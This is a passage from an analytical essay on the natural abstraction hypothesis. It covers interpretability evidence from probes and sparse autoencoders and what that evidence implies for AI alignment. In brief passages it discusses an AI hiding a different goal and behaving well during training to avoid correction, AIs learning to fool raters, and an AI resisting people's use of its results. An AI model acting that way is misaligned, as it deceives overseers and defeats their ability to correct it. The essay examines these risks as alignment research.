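A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post gave another reason to expect several versions of a concept. Even a good summary may be too large for a person to remember or reason with, so they have to drop part of it. The reader compared this to lossy file compression, where the best method depends on what the file's owner wants from it, unlike in lossless compression. JPEG images, for instance, discard fine variation in colour more readily than in brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to it. A species that relied on subtle colours would want a different format.

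A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose two things about a woman are worth knowing, how much she likes quiet and how much she likes company. They are independent, and each follows a bell curve of the same width across the population. Her neighbours are a drummer and a man who gives parties, and each can store only a few bits about her. For the drummer, an error about quiet is 16 times as costly as an equally large error about company, and for the host it is the reverse. If cost grows with the square of the error, a standard result in information theory is that each neighbour should give the more important quantity

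½ log₂ 16 = 2

more bits than the other one, provided he has that many to spare.

With 2 bits or fewer, the drummer should therefore store only her liking for quiet and the host only her liking for company, so their summaries share no information. With 4 bits, the drummer should give 3 to quiet and 1 to company, and the host should do the reverse. With 20 bits, the split is 11 to 9, and both neighbours know both quantities to within about 1/500 of their usual variation. Someone who cared only 4 times as much about quiet as about company would give quiet 1 extra bit, so small changes in what a person cares about lead to small changes in the best summary.

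This is consistent with the theorems about natural latents, because both neighbours could be storing parts of the same latent, and the guarantee that two natural latents determine each other only applies to people who store nearly all of it. But it counts against discreteness for minds with little memory, whose best summaries can vary continuously even when the full summary is unique. The differences matter less with more memory. The reader suspected the problem might be most serious for values, which would make sense if a complete summary of what someone values is much larger than anyone can think about at once.

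Wentworth replied that people can refer to a summary without storing it. The genome of an English oak has about 740 million letters, too many for anyone to remember, but a botanist can talk and reason about it and plan how to read it. He also pointed out that when people first saw under a microscope that wood was made of cells, they didn't conclude that the things they had been calling trees were something else. Their concept already referred to more than they knew. This is close to Putnam's view that a speaker can refer to H₂O without knowing any chemistry.

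The reply works well for oaks, because every oak contains copies of its DNA, which anyone with the right equipment can check. It helps less when the examples have more than one thing in common, or when more than one thing explains them. A person can refer to "whatever explains the things Ana wants", but her receipts and her conversations may have different explanations. Similarly, a buyer in Canton who pointed at a tray of old and new jade and asked for more of whatever it was would have been pointing at two minerals.

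## Single and split concepts inside neural networks

Researchers who use examples to look for a concept inside a neural network face the same ambiguity as the jade buyer. If they find several features where they expected one, the concept's name may cover several kinds of thing, the network may process one kind of thing in several ways, or the measuring tool may have split something the network processes as a unit.

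### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe tests whether a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled true or false, records the activations h, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

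P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the labels as well as possible. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means that the probe has everything backwards. Researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

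A probe requires someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a "dictionary" of directions, using only a few of them for each input. Its training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total use of the dictionary),

where λ sets how strongly to penalise heavy use. The usual name for the dictionary's entries is "latents", but "features" avoids confusion with latent variables.

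*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a condition that interpretability researchers often hope for, in which no unit stands for two concepts. A one-to-one match also requires that no concept be spread over several units. For jade, there would be one feature that is active for all jade and nothing else. Researchers would find it again with a different dictionary or a different set of examples, and altering it would alter what the model does with jade. (Failing to find such a feature wouldn't prove that the concept is missing, since the network might store it in a form that linear methods can't read.)

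### Dictionaries of different sizes

Base64 is a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. In an early study, a small sparse autoencoder had one feature for base64 text, and a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether features in larger autoencoder dictionaries add information that smaller ones lack. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an old language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two more on the newer Gemma 2 2B. They then added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature contributed new information. If it rose, the feature duplicated information already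 in the smaller dictionary.

In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features in the smallest dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Many of the others were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary, and some seemed to combine several of the smaller dictionary's features.

To study the combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 feature directions in one large dictionary from only 2,304 parts, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E, among others. A language model that read only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so many of the large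 dictionary's features may contain something the parts leave out. They concluded that no size of dictionary gives a complete list of indivisible features, and were unsure whether such a list exists.

The training objective alone can produce combined features. In one example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can use a single "blue square" feature. If all directions have length 1 and colours are at right angles to shapes, the first dictionary uses 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity and the second uses √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the same activations, so the objective favours the second only because its activity penalty is lower, even though the network hasn't changed.

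*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes more generally that this kind of method "cannot help splitting hierarchies". As the dictionary grows, its categories become finer until every direction in which the data lie has its own feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a simple case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features gets a better training score than the best dictionary of two.

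General features can also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that breaks into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. The general feature may instead survive but stop responding to question marks once they have their own feature, which researchers call absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for using features with similar directions at the same time. This reduced splitting and absorption without making the rebuilt activations less accurate, which is further evidence that much of the splitting comes from the tool.

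The split features correspond to real categories, since base64 text contains both letters and digits. These categories nest as kinds of snow do, and a network could easily use both the general one and the specific ones. If abstractions are discrete, one might expect the number of features for a concept to stay constant over some range of dictionary sizes. But an autoencoder that divides everything it can would hide such a plateau, so failing to find one is weak evidence against discreteness.

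### How many directions for truth?

Probes don't have this tendency to divide concepts, but researchers using them have also found several directions for what seems to be one concept. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) gave three language models questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether each model's answer was correct. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge questions, but probes transferred badly between most other pairs of datasets, including between general knowledge and mathematics or biology.

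The directions differed too, with most cosines below 0.5, although the two most similar general-knowledge sets had a cosine above 0.7. A probe trained on six datasets didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted sum of six separate probes. Azizian and colleagues concluded that the models probably have several irreconcilable geometries of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines, none above 0.31, for three question sets and five models.

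"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a cosine just under 0.5, which is an angle of slightly more than 60 degrees. The main model in the 2025 study has a 3,584-dimensional space, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

An ordinary cosine can also make similar probes look different. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of two others. The probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but they rank examples very similarly because nearly all the variation is along the axis they share. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a cosine of 100/109, or about 0.92.

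In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a weighted cosine of this kind explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They tested five kinds of truth on a large Llama model: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but it failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, including the one where the model deferred to the user. They concluded that general and specific truth directions coexist.

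The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it looks. Suppose seven tasks each have their own direction at right angles to the others, and correct and incorrect answers to each task differ only along that task's direction. The sum of the seven directions has a cosine of only 0.38 with each, yet it classifies all seven tasks perfectly. It would fail on an eighth task with its own perpendicular direction. Azizian and colleagues had found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and took this as evidence that there was no shared direction. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a shared direction, since a probe trained only on definitions could not have added in a separate direction for fiction.

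Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still predicted truth in their own domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing a smaller model's activations along the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and using only factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

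Part of the split comes from how developers train the network. Before the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, probes for ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on cases where the model gave in to a user. After that training, the same probing method applied to the same facts gave an AUROC of 0.62 in the largest model and 0.59 in a smaller one.

Whether a concept looks single or split also depends on which layers researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10 of a 32-layer model, these probes got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but probes in the middle layers classified them well. Someone who stopped at layer 7 might conclude that the model has separate representations of truth for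 positive and negative sentences. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, presumably after the model had computed the answer.

There may also be a real difference between subjects, at least for the probes of a model's own answers. A model is right about biology if it has learned the relevant fact, and right about arithmetic if it carries out the steps correctly. Because these have different causes, success at one may reveal little about success at the other. If so, natural latents give no reason to expect a shared variable for correctness across the two subjects, though they still give a reason to expect one within a subject. For instance, two independent reports on whether Paris is in France are related through the truth of that statement.

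The results are evidence against the simplest one-to-one match, in which one direction both detects truth in new domains and steers the model's answers. Condensation fits the results better, since it allows some variables to apply to all the domains and others to only a few. By one estimate from Ying and colleagues, most of the capacity for truth lies in parts of the space that three to six domains share. But counting directions can overstate the number of abstractions. Ying and colleagues found at least five general directions at right angles to one another that each predicted truth well in every domain, and these may be copies of the same information.

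### Comparing models with people

A model might have a single feature for "justice" that does not match what people mean by justice. Researchers can look for such mismatches by giving people and models the same task.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, repeating two experiments that psychologists had done with people. They sorted the answers into categories such as sensation, emotion, social life and word association, then compared models with people on how often each word led to each category. For 293 nouns, the best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In the other experiment, with 236 words, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not match people more closely. The models gave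 more word associations than people and fewer answers about feelings, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people.

The gap nearly closed when models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. The rating task used different words, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the difference lies in what models mention first rather than in what they can distinguish. These models have different abstract concepts from people if a concept is whatever information comes to mind by default, as Machery proposes, but they are much closer to people if having a concept means being able to make the right judgments with it. Wentworth's hypothesis is about the variables a mind uses, which neither task measures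 directly.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used a board game in which players match words to 480 colours. They collected answers for 100 words from 325 people and compared them with the answers of 162 models trained to match pictures with captions. The models' answers were close to people's for foods and plants, but not for abstract, subjective or pop-culture words. Models often defaulted to blue when their uncertainty was high.

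Falling back on blue suggests that the model has no good answer rather than a rival concept. Other mismatches are cultural. The mostly Spanish-speaking players usually chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song about a yellow tractor, though real tractors are more often red or green. A British farmer might well disagree with them about the colour and still have the same concept of a tractor. Models trained on carefully selected data had fewer severe mismatches than models trained on huge unfiltered datasets, so at least some of the mismatch comes from the training data.

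Studies of ordinary objects find much stronger agreement. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time. The similarity between its internal representations of two words correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. When these representations were used to choose the odd one out of three objects, the choice matched people's 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Xu and colleagues also report that the representations closely match activity in the human brain.

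The objects were mostly physical things, which have plenty of structure that doesn't depend on what people think of them. Human-compatibility, the claim that people use the natural abstractions, is most plausible for such things. But the agreement may have another source. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models with people on 128 objects, including a lion and a banjo. One of the best predictors of agreement was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions, while the number of parameters mattered little. Such a large effect from this kind of training would be surprising if the agreement came only from structure in the world.

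### Concepts that people don't have

Some machine abstractions may match no human concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Schut and colleagues searched inside the chess program AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't already use. They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind.

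This supports the claim that general-purpose minds can learn natural abstractions they don't yet have. It also suggests that humans lack some useful concepts, even for a game they have studied for centuries. However, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts they could teach, so their success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a grandmaster could never learn, or whether a different chess program would have the same concepts.

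Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. When researchers find a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews and label it "sentiment", they tend to assume that it matches their own concept of sentiment. A new label would remind them to check. To demonstrate the idea, Hewitt's team added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

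They reject the view that larger models will automatically come to share human concepts. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen because machines will soon do things that people can't. But surpassing people doesn't always widen this gap, because a machine can also do so by using familiar concepts faster or more accurately, as a calculator does with multiplication. AlphaZero is better evidence for their view because the grandmasters had something new to learn from it.

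New words would also help with split concepts. Once chemists had the words "jadeite" and "nephrite", a buyer could ask for one of them. But a new word's precision depends on the examples used to teach it. If the examples of varied answers differ in both vocabulary and opinion, the model's new word may refer to either kind of variation or to both.

### A test with a known answer

To find out where a split comes from, an experimenter could start with the jade example, where we can calculate the natural latent in advance. They would simulate 100,000 stones, with jadeite, nephrite and soapstone in the same proportions as the crate, and break each stone into two fragments. Every network would receive the density and hardness of the first fragment. Some networks would learn to predict the same measurements for the second fragment, some would learn to predict the price a shop will offer, where shops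 don't distinguish between the two kinds of jade, and some would learn to predict both.

Each group should include networks with different designs and starting values. Their middle layers should be narrow, because a network with spare capacity might represent the mineral even if its task didn't depend on it. The experimenter would then train sparse autoencoders of several sizes on those layers.

If an autoencoder lists separate features for jadeite and nephrite, researchers can then swap them to test whether the network uses them differently. They give the network a jadeite stone, remove the jadeite feature's contribution from the middle layer and add an equally strong contribution from the nephrite feature. If the network now predicts a density of 3.0 instead of 3.4, the two features function differently. If its prediction doesn't change, they function as one feature in the network.

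The usual ways of comparing features can't replace this step. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or be at right angles and always be active together. They also analyse a score for how similarly two features affect the network's output. When those effects are linear,

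similarity of effects = similarity of activity × cosine between effects.

Jadeite and nephrite features are never active on the same stone, so their activation similarity is zero. This makes the score zero too, even if both features raise the predicted price by the same amount. Swapping one feature for the other compares only their effects.

The formulations make different predictions about how many kinds of jade the networks will distinguish:

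| Formulation | Predicting the other fragment | Predicting the price | Predicting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each human concept is one abstraction | One | One | One |
| Natural latents | Two | One | No exact natural latent, so no clear prediction |
| Condensation | Two | One | Two, plus a general variable for jade |
| Universality alone | Same number in nearly all networks | Same number in nearly all networks | Same number in nearly all networks |

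The predictions for natural latents and condensation assume that a network with little room stores only what it needs, which nobody has proved.

If the autoencoders find two jade features in the networks that predict prices, but swapping them makes no difference, the autoencoders have split something that functions as one feature in the network. If the two are interchangeable in some networks but not in others with the same task, the split depends on the network. If nearly all the networks that predict the other fragment distinguish the minerals, and nearly all those that predict prices don't, the split comes from how a stone is related, in the world, to what the networks predict.

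The experimenter could then repeat the test on a language model by adding text about an invented stone to its training data. The stone would have one name but come in two kinds, which differ in weight but not in price. The experimenter would ask the model about the stone's weight and price, and the same swap should change only the answers about weight.

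## What each formulation implies for aligning AI

If a network passed the swap test for jadeite and nephrite, the experimenter would know that it had a separate variable for each mineral and where to find them. The network still wouldn't try to obtain either mineral. An AI can have a concept that people have located and still not act on it, much as a con man may understand exactly what his victim values and use this only to rob her. An AI can also have a concept that nobody is able to locate.

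The hopeful argument about alignment has to get past all of these stages. It has three premises:

1. Human values, or the things people value, are natural abstractions.
2. A capable AI will learn them in a fairly simple form.
3. Training or direct editing can make them the AI's target.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* is an early version of this argument. Wentworth thought there was about a 10% chance that researchers would produce an AI that pursues human values if they only kept making networks larger and using whatever works in practice.

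### From a model of values to a goal

One objection to the first premise is that values are an accident. Evolution gave people a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help their ancestors reproduce, and other minds seem to have no reason to summarise the jumble as people do. Wentworth replied that a tree's biology is just as much of a jumble, yet "tree" is still a good summary of what matters at a distance. He expected "human" to be a natural abstraction in the same way, and values to be part of the information it contains, as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree.

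A quick test for natural abstractions, suggested in the discussion under the post, is whether people can usually pick up the idea from a few examples without a definition. Human values seem to pass. But people can also feel they share an idea that nothing fits. Many would say they know what a perfectly fair voting system is, although the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

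The second premise depends on what the AI has to predict. One reader pointed out that a system could be good enough at physics to design fusion reactors, and therefore dangerous, without any model of what people want. This is less of a worry for systems that learn from human writing, since predicting what people will write is hard without some model of what they care about.

For the third premise, Wentworth imagined training in two steps. A network first learns to predict the world and, with luck, forms a simple variable for human values. A second learner with access to the first network's variables then trains on data about what people want, such as ratings of the AI's behaviour. Ratings are always an imperfect measure of values because raters can be careless or fooled. But if a variable for values is already there, the easiest way to predict the ratings may be to use it rather than to model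 the raters and their mistakes.

This requires data that are good enough to point to values but too noisy for the learner to model the raters' errors. Wentworth acknowledged that such data may not exist. If the first network did have a simple variable for values, which he thought about 70% likely, he gave the second step a 10–20% chance of working. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was that people would try many training methods and keep those whose results looked good, which would select for systems that look good.

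He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half of that. People would have to rely on the first aligned AI to help align later ones, with no sure way to check that it was aligned. But an AI pursuing a correct model of human values would have no reason to pass on a distorted one, while an AI that had only learned to please its raters would probably build a successor better at fooling them.

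Engineers could also skip the second learner, find the variable for values inside the first network and use it directly. Wentworth doubted that anyone would recognise it, because nobody knew what kind of mathematical object to look for. *Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, describes a similar plan to build a fairly simple decision-making system around a network's representation of human values. Dovetail considers the plan far from sufficient for a safe superintelligence, but thinks it could be a key stage in a more gradual programme.

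### Values and the things people value

In the 2020 post, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that human values themselves have a simple representation. He later retreated from this, saying that the 70% had been for a different claim, that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. These inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, friends and liberty. He had raised his estimate for this claim to at least 85%, but was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures.

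The two claims would be useful for different things. Ana, the smoker who says she wants to stop, cares about her health, cigarettes, money and what her friends think of her. If all of these are natural abstractions, an AI could understand her when she asks for help quitting. But it wouldn't know from that alone how many bad-tempered weeks she would accept in exchange for healthier lungs.

An AI could ask a person what she wants, but on AXRP Wentworth was sceptical that people can say. He suggested that someone who names kale salad as their favourite food may be trying to make a good impression. People also leave out most of their conditions. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI how to make a material with unusual properties and doesn't think to add that it shouldn't cover the Earth with solar panels to power the work. An AI with ordinary concepts of the Earth and solar panels would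 understand that condition if someone stated it. But there are endless conditions of this kind, and a person who relies on natural inputs alone has to state each one.

### What an engineer would gain

If only the hypothesis's claims about the world are true, then an AI's effects on distant parts of the world have a short description, even if its workings are obscure. This might help limit side effects. On AXRP, Wentworth linked this idea to attainable utility preservation, Alex Turner's proposal to measure an AI's impact by how much it changes the ability of many agents to achieve their goals. Most goals concern distant things, so an average over many goals picks out the information that travels far. Wentworth thought this approach would more or less work for telling an AI not to wreck the rest of the world. But an AI that avoids large effects also avoids large beneficial ones, and may resist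 people's attempts to use its results to make large changes.

Universality would tell an engineer more about the AI. A concept found in one network would probably also exist in its successor, so researchers wouldn't have to start again with every new system. One reader gave the example of asking an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells but not the molecules. This is hard to specify for a machine that has no concept of a cell. If universality is true, a capable machine will have that concept, and the problem disappears as machines improve. Discreteness would help too, because a rough indication of the concept would be enough. But universality doesn't imply that any particular human concept is natural, so the engineer would still need evidence that it is.

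If a concept is a natural latent over some observations, an AI that predicts those observations equally well and explains what they share must have the concept in some form. The theory also lets an engineer measure the mediation and redundancy errors of a variable inside the network before deciding what to call it. Researchers often label a unit by looking at the examples that activate it, but the label can be misleading if the unit is only a fragment of something. Starting with variables that meet the mediation and redundancy conditions would avoid some of these mistakes. For values, though, someone would first have to choose which observations to use as the parts, and Ana's receipts and her conversations give different answers. The function from the AI's variables to the human concept may also be too hard to compute.

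Of the standards based on learners, only indispensability lets an engineer infer from an AI's good performance that it has a concept. On the convergent version, whether an AI shares human concepts depends on how closely its design and the pressures on it resemble those of people. This gives designers something to adjust, such as the image resolutions in the classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained, but a new design or a more powerful system might lose the resemblance.

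| Formulation, if true | Does the AI have the concept? | Can people find it? | Does the AI act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world abstracts well | Not implied, though there is a short summary to learn | No help | No help |
| Universality | Yes, if the concept is natural and the AI is general enough | Easier, because there are fewer candidates | No guarantee |
| Natural latents | Yes, in some form, if the AI predicts the same parts and explains what they share | There is a test for candidates, but the translation may be too hard to compute | No guarantee |
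| Abstractions indispensable for a task | Yes, if the AI does the task well | No help | Only as far as the task requires |
| Abstractions useful for a task | Perhaps | No help | No guarantee |
| Convergence under shared pressures | Yes, if the AI shares the relevant pressures and design | Easier in systems that resemble those already studied | No guarantee |

None of the formulations guarantees that an AI will pursue a human concept as a goal, though natural abstractions would arguably help indirectly. Training can go wrong by giving an AI a goal that only roughly matches the one its designers intended. If the intended goal is a natural abstraction, the AI will probably have an accurate concept of it, so there is less reason to expect a rough match.

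A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that natural abstractions could make a different failure more likely. An AI might learn exactly what its designers want, keep some other goal, and behave well during training so that nobody changes that goal. An accurate concept of the designers' wishes makes this easier. Both arguments seem right to me. Natural abstractions would reduce misunderstanding, but they wouldn't stop an AI that understands its designers' goals from pretending to share them.

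### Telling the candidates apart

Charlie Steiner's worry was that several natural abstractions fit the name "human values". How much this matters depends on how often they disagree.

Suppose an AI contains k variables that might be what people mean by "human values", and that one of them is the intended one. An engineer picks cases at random and asks people whether each outcome is good. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the intended one in a fraction d of cases. If the labels are correct, a wrong candidate survives n labels with probability (1 − d)^n, which is at most e^(−dn). The chance that any of the k − 1 wrong candidates survives is therefore at most (k − 1)e^(−dn). To bring this down to a probability p, the engineer needs about

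n = ln((k − 1) / p) / d

independent labels. The results for p = 1% are:

| Number of candidates (k) | Fraction of cases on which they differ (d) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 680 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,150 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,840 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6,800 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 68,000 |
| 10 | 0% | No number is enough |

Going from ten candidates to a million less than triples the work, but making the candidates ten times as similar multiplies it by ten. Steiner's worry is therefore serious mainly if the different versions of "human values" hardly ever disagree.

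The last row applies to candidates that differ only outside the cases available for labelling. Before the shipment of jadeite arrived, Chinese buyers could have labelled every piece of jade in the country without settling whether the word covered jadeite. One reader of Wentworth's post made a similar point about values. During training, people's wellbeing might correlate with smiles, dopamine levels and bank balances, but a powerful AI could later separate these by producing enormous numbers of tiny smiling faces.

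The calculation also depends on whether values themselves are natural abstractions or only their inputs are. If only the inputs are, the AI has no variable for values, and the engineer has to learn how the inputs combine. Suppose there are 20 inputs, each present or absent in any given outcome. If people's values are a weighted sum of the inputs, with ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ candidate rules for combining them. About 5,100 labels are enough to eliminate, with 99% confidence, every candidate that differs from the right one in more than 1% of cases. If the inputs could combine in any way, people would have to judge nearly all of the million or so possible combinations.

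#### When the labels are wrong

Random labeling mistakes are a minor problem. If labelers get 10% of cases wrong at random, the engineer can't reject a candidate for one disagreement, but she can keep the candidate that agrees with the most labels. With ten candidates and d = 1%, she needs about 1,700 labels instead of 680.

Predictable mistakes are much worse. Suppose people always misjudge the same 1% of cases, perhaps because these involve frauds too complicated for them to follow. One of the AI's variables may be "what people will say is good", which agrees with every label, while the intended variable agrees with only 99%. After 680 labels, the intended variable has about a 0.1% chance of matching them all, and further labels only make the engineer more confident in the wrong choice. A critic of Wentworth's post thought that a good predictor would contain several such variables, one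 for each group of people whose opinions it had to predict, so at least one would probably fit the data better than values do.

These numbers also illustrate what Wentworth's range of suitable data might look like. If the other eight candidates are each wrong in at least 10% of cases, 68 labels are enough to eliminate them. The intended variable still has about an even chance of matching every label. If it does, the labels can't distinguish it from "what people will say is good", and the result depends on which of the two is easier for the learner to use. The engineer therefore has to stop adding labels early and hope that the intended variable is the easier one.

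#### When the AI chooses the cases

The labels come from random cases, but an AI that acts on a concept chooses which cases to bring about. Suppose that 2% of the plans it considers are good, and that a wrong candidate classifies all of these as good, along with another 1% that are bad. The candidate classifies 99% of plans correctly. But an AI that picks at random from the plans classified as good will pick a bad one a third of the time. If the bad plans tend to score highest, an AI that picks the best-scoring plan will do even worse.

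An engineer who can find the candidates inside the network can look for cases on which two of them disagree and ask people about only those, instead of labelling cases at random. Each correct answer eliminates at least one candidate, so ten candidates need at most nine questions, even if they agree in 99.99% of ordinary cases. This would be a large benefit of interpretability research. The method also works for cases outside the training data, provided the engineer can describe them and people can judge them correctly. It can't help if the intended concept isn't among the candidates.

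### Doubts about the mathematics

Another alignment researcher, who had independently hoped for a theory like Wentworth's, questioned him about it at length and published a mostly disappointed review. A good theory might help people recognise human concepts inside an AI, tell them apart from similar ones, or shape the AI's training so that it learned them. The reviewer liked Wentworth's intuitions but found that his theorems supported much less than his descriptions of them suggested.

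People can guess the usual width and tint of a window by looking at other windows, and Wentworth's theory of redundant information was supposed to explain why this makes "window" a natural abstraction. A reviewer objected that Wentworth's theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, while there are finitely many windows. The reviewer also wondered whether it was circular to define "window" by what one can learn from other windows.

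The reviewer also objected to Wentworth's attempt to show that systems with good summaries have simple probability distributions. The theorem assumes that a small summary of the observations exists. For a gear, a single number can summarise what any patch reveals about its rotation. The reviewer thought the interesting question was when and why the world allows such summaries, which the theorem left unanswered by assuming them. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap and that he had been confusing a small amount of shared information with a small summary of what the observations reveal about that information.

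Work on natural latents has since resolved some of this. The theorems apply to systems with as few as two parts and give explicit error bounds. They don't establish that natural latents are common in the world, so the reviewer's question about when good summaries exist is still open.

The reviewer's other doubt matters more for alignment. The reviewer guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows will admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses will depend on the details of its design, training and goals. The labelling calculation suggests that having many candidates is not a problem in itself, but it assumes that the intended concept is among them. If the reviewer is right, an AI might never have formed that concept.

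### Whether more capable machines will think less like people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI alignment, expects advanced AI to think in concepts utterly alien to people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that this accounted for most of their disagreement. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about AI's concepts.

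Wentworth considered what would follow if natural abstraction failed. In an extreme case, the AI couldn't faithfully represent human concepts, so it couldn't pursue human values or reliably follow instructions. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would use its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fit this concept and needed fewer resources. Researchers studying its internals would find only rough correlations with human concepts. Wentworth thought a 99% probability of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world. If natural abstraction works, most of these approaches to alignment become possible, though none is certain to succeed.

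An AI's concepts may differ from ours partly because some human concepts are responses to limited ability. People treat a coin toss as a 50–50 chance because they can't measure the coin's spin and the movement of the air. A machine that could measure both would have less use for the idea of a fair toss. There may also be useful patterns that no person could hold in mind at once.

The gas in a box is a counterexample. Even a machine with much better instruments has to rely on temperature and volume, as a physicist does, because the gas is chaotic. It is hard to say whether people are more like the coin or the gas. An AI that could simulate every neuron in someone's brain wouldn't need a variable for her values, but the simulation would take so much measurement and computation that less precise summaries will probably stay useful for a long time.

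Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was less extreme than Wentworth's summary of his view. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected larger differences between human and AI concepts related to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on the reader as well as the proof, and an AI that doesn't experience effort may have no such category. Yudkowsky thought that human values and corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, depend heavily on facts about human minds in this way.

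If he is right, evidence about trees and gases is a poor guide to values. But several readers pointed out that an AI has to predict people, whose behaviour depends on their minds. One compared this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. An AI might likewise predict people's confused statements about their values better if it clearly understood what they were trying to express. Another reader argued that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't learn anything from human science books either, and would have to rediscover science for itself.

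These replies make it more likely that a capable AI will have a model of human concepts, but they don't show that it will use those concepts for its own purposes. An astronomer, for example, knows what people mean by "sunrise" but calculates with the rotation of the Earth. One participant in a related discussion expected powerful AIs to converge on similar ways of modelling the world that differ from the human way. Universality would then hold among AIs, but people would still have to translate between the AIs' concepts and their own.

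An AI's model of people can also fail when they are no longer there to correct it. Suppose an AI uses its own concepts to predict whether its owner will approve of something. While she is present, her reactions keep its predictions accurate. But if it has to work out what she would have wanted in a situation she never faces, it has no reactions from her to correct the model's errors.

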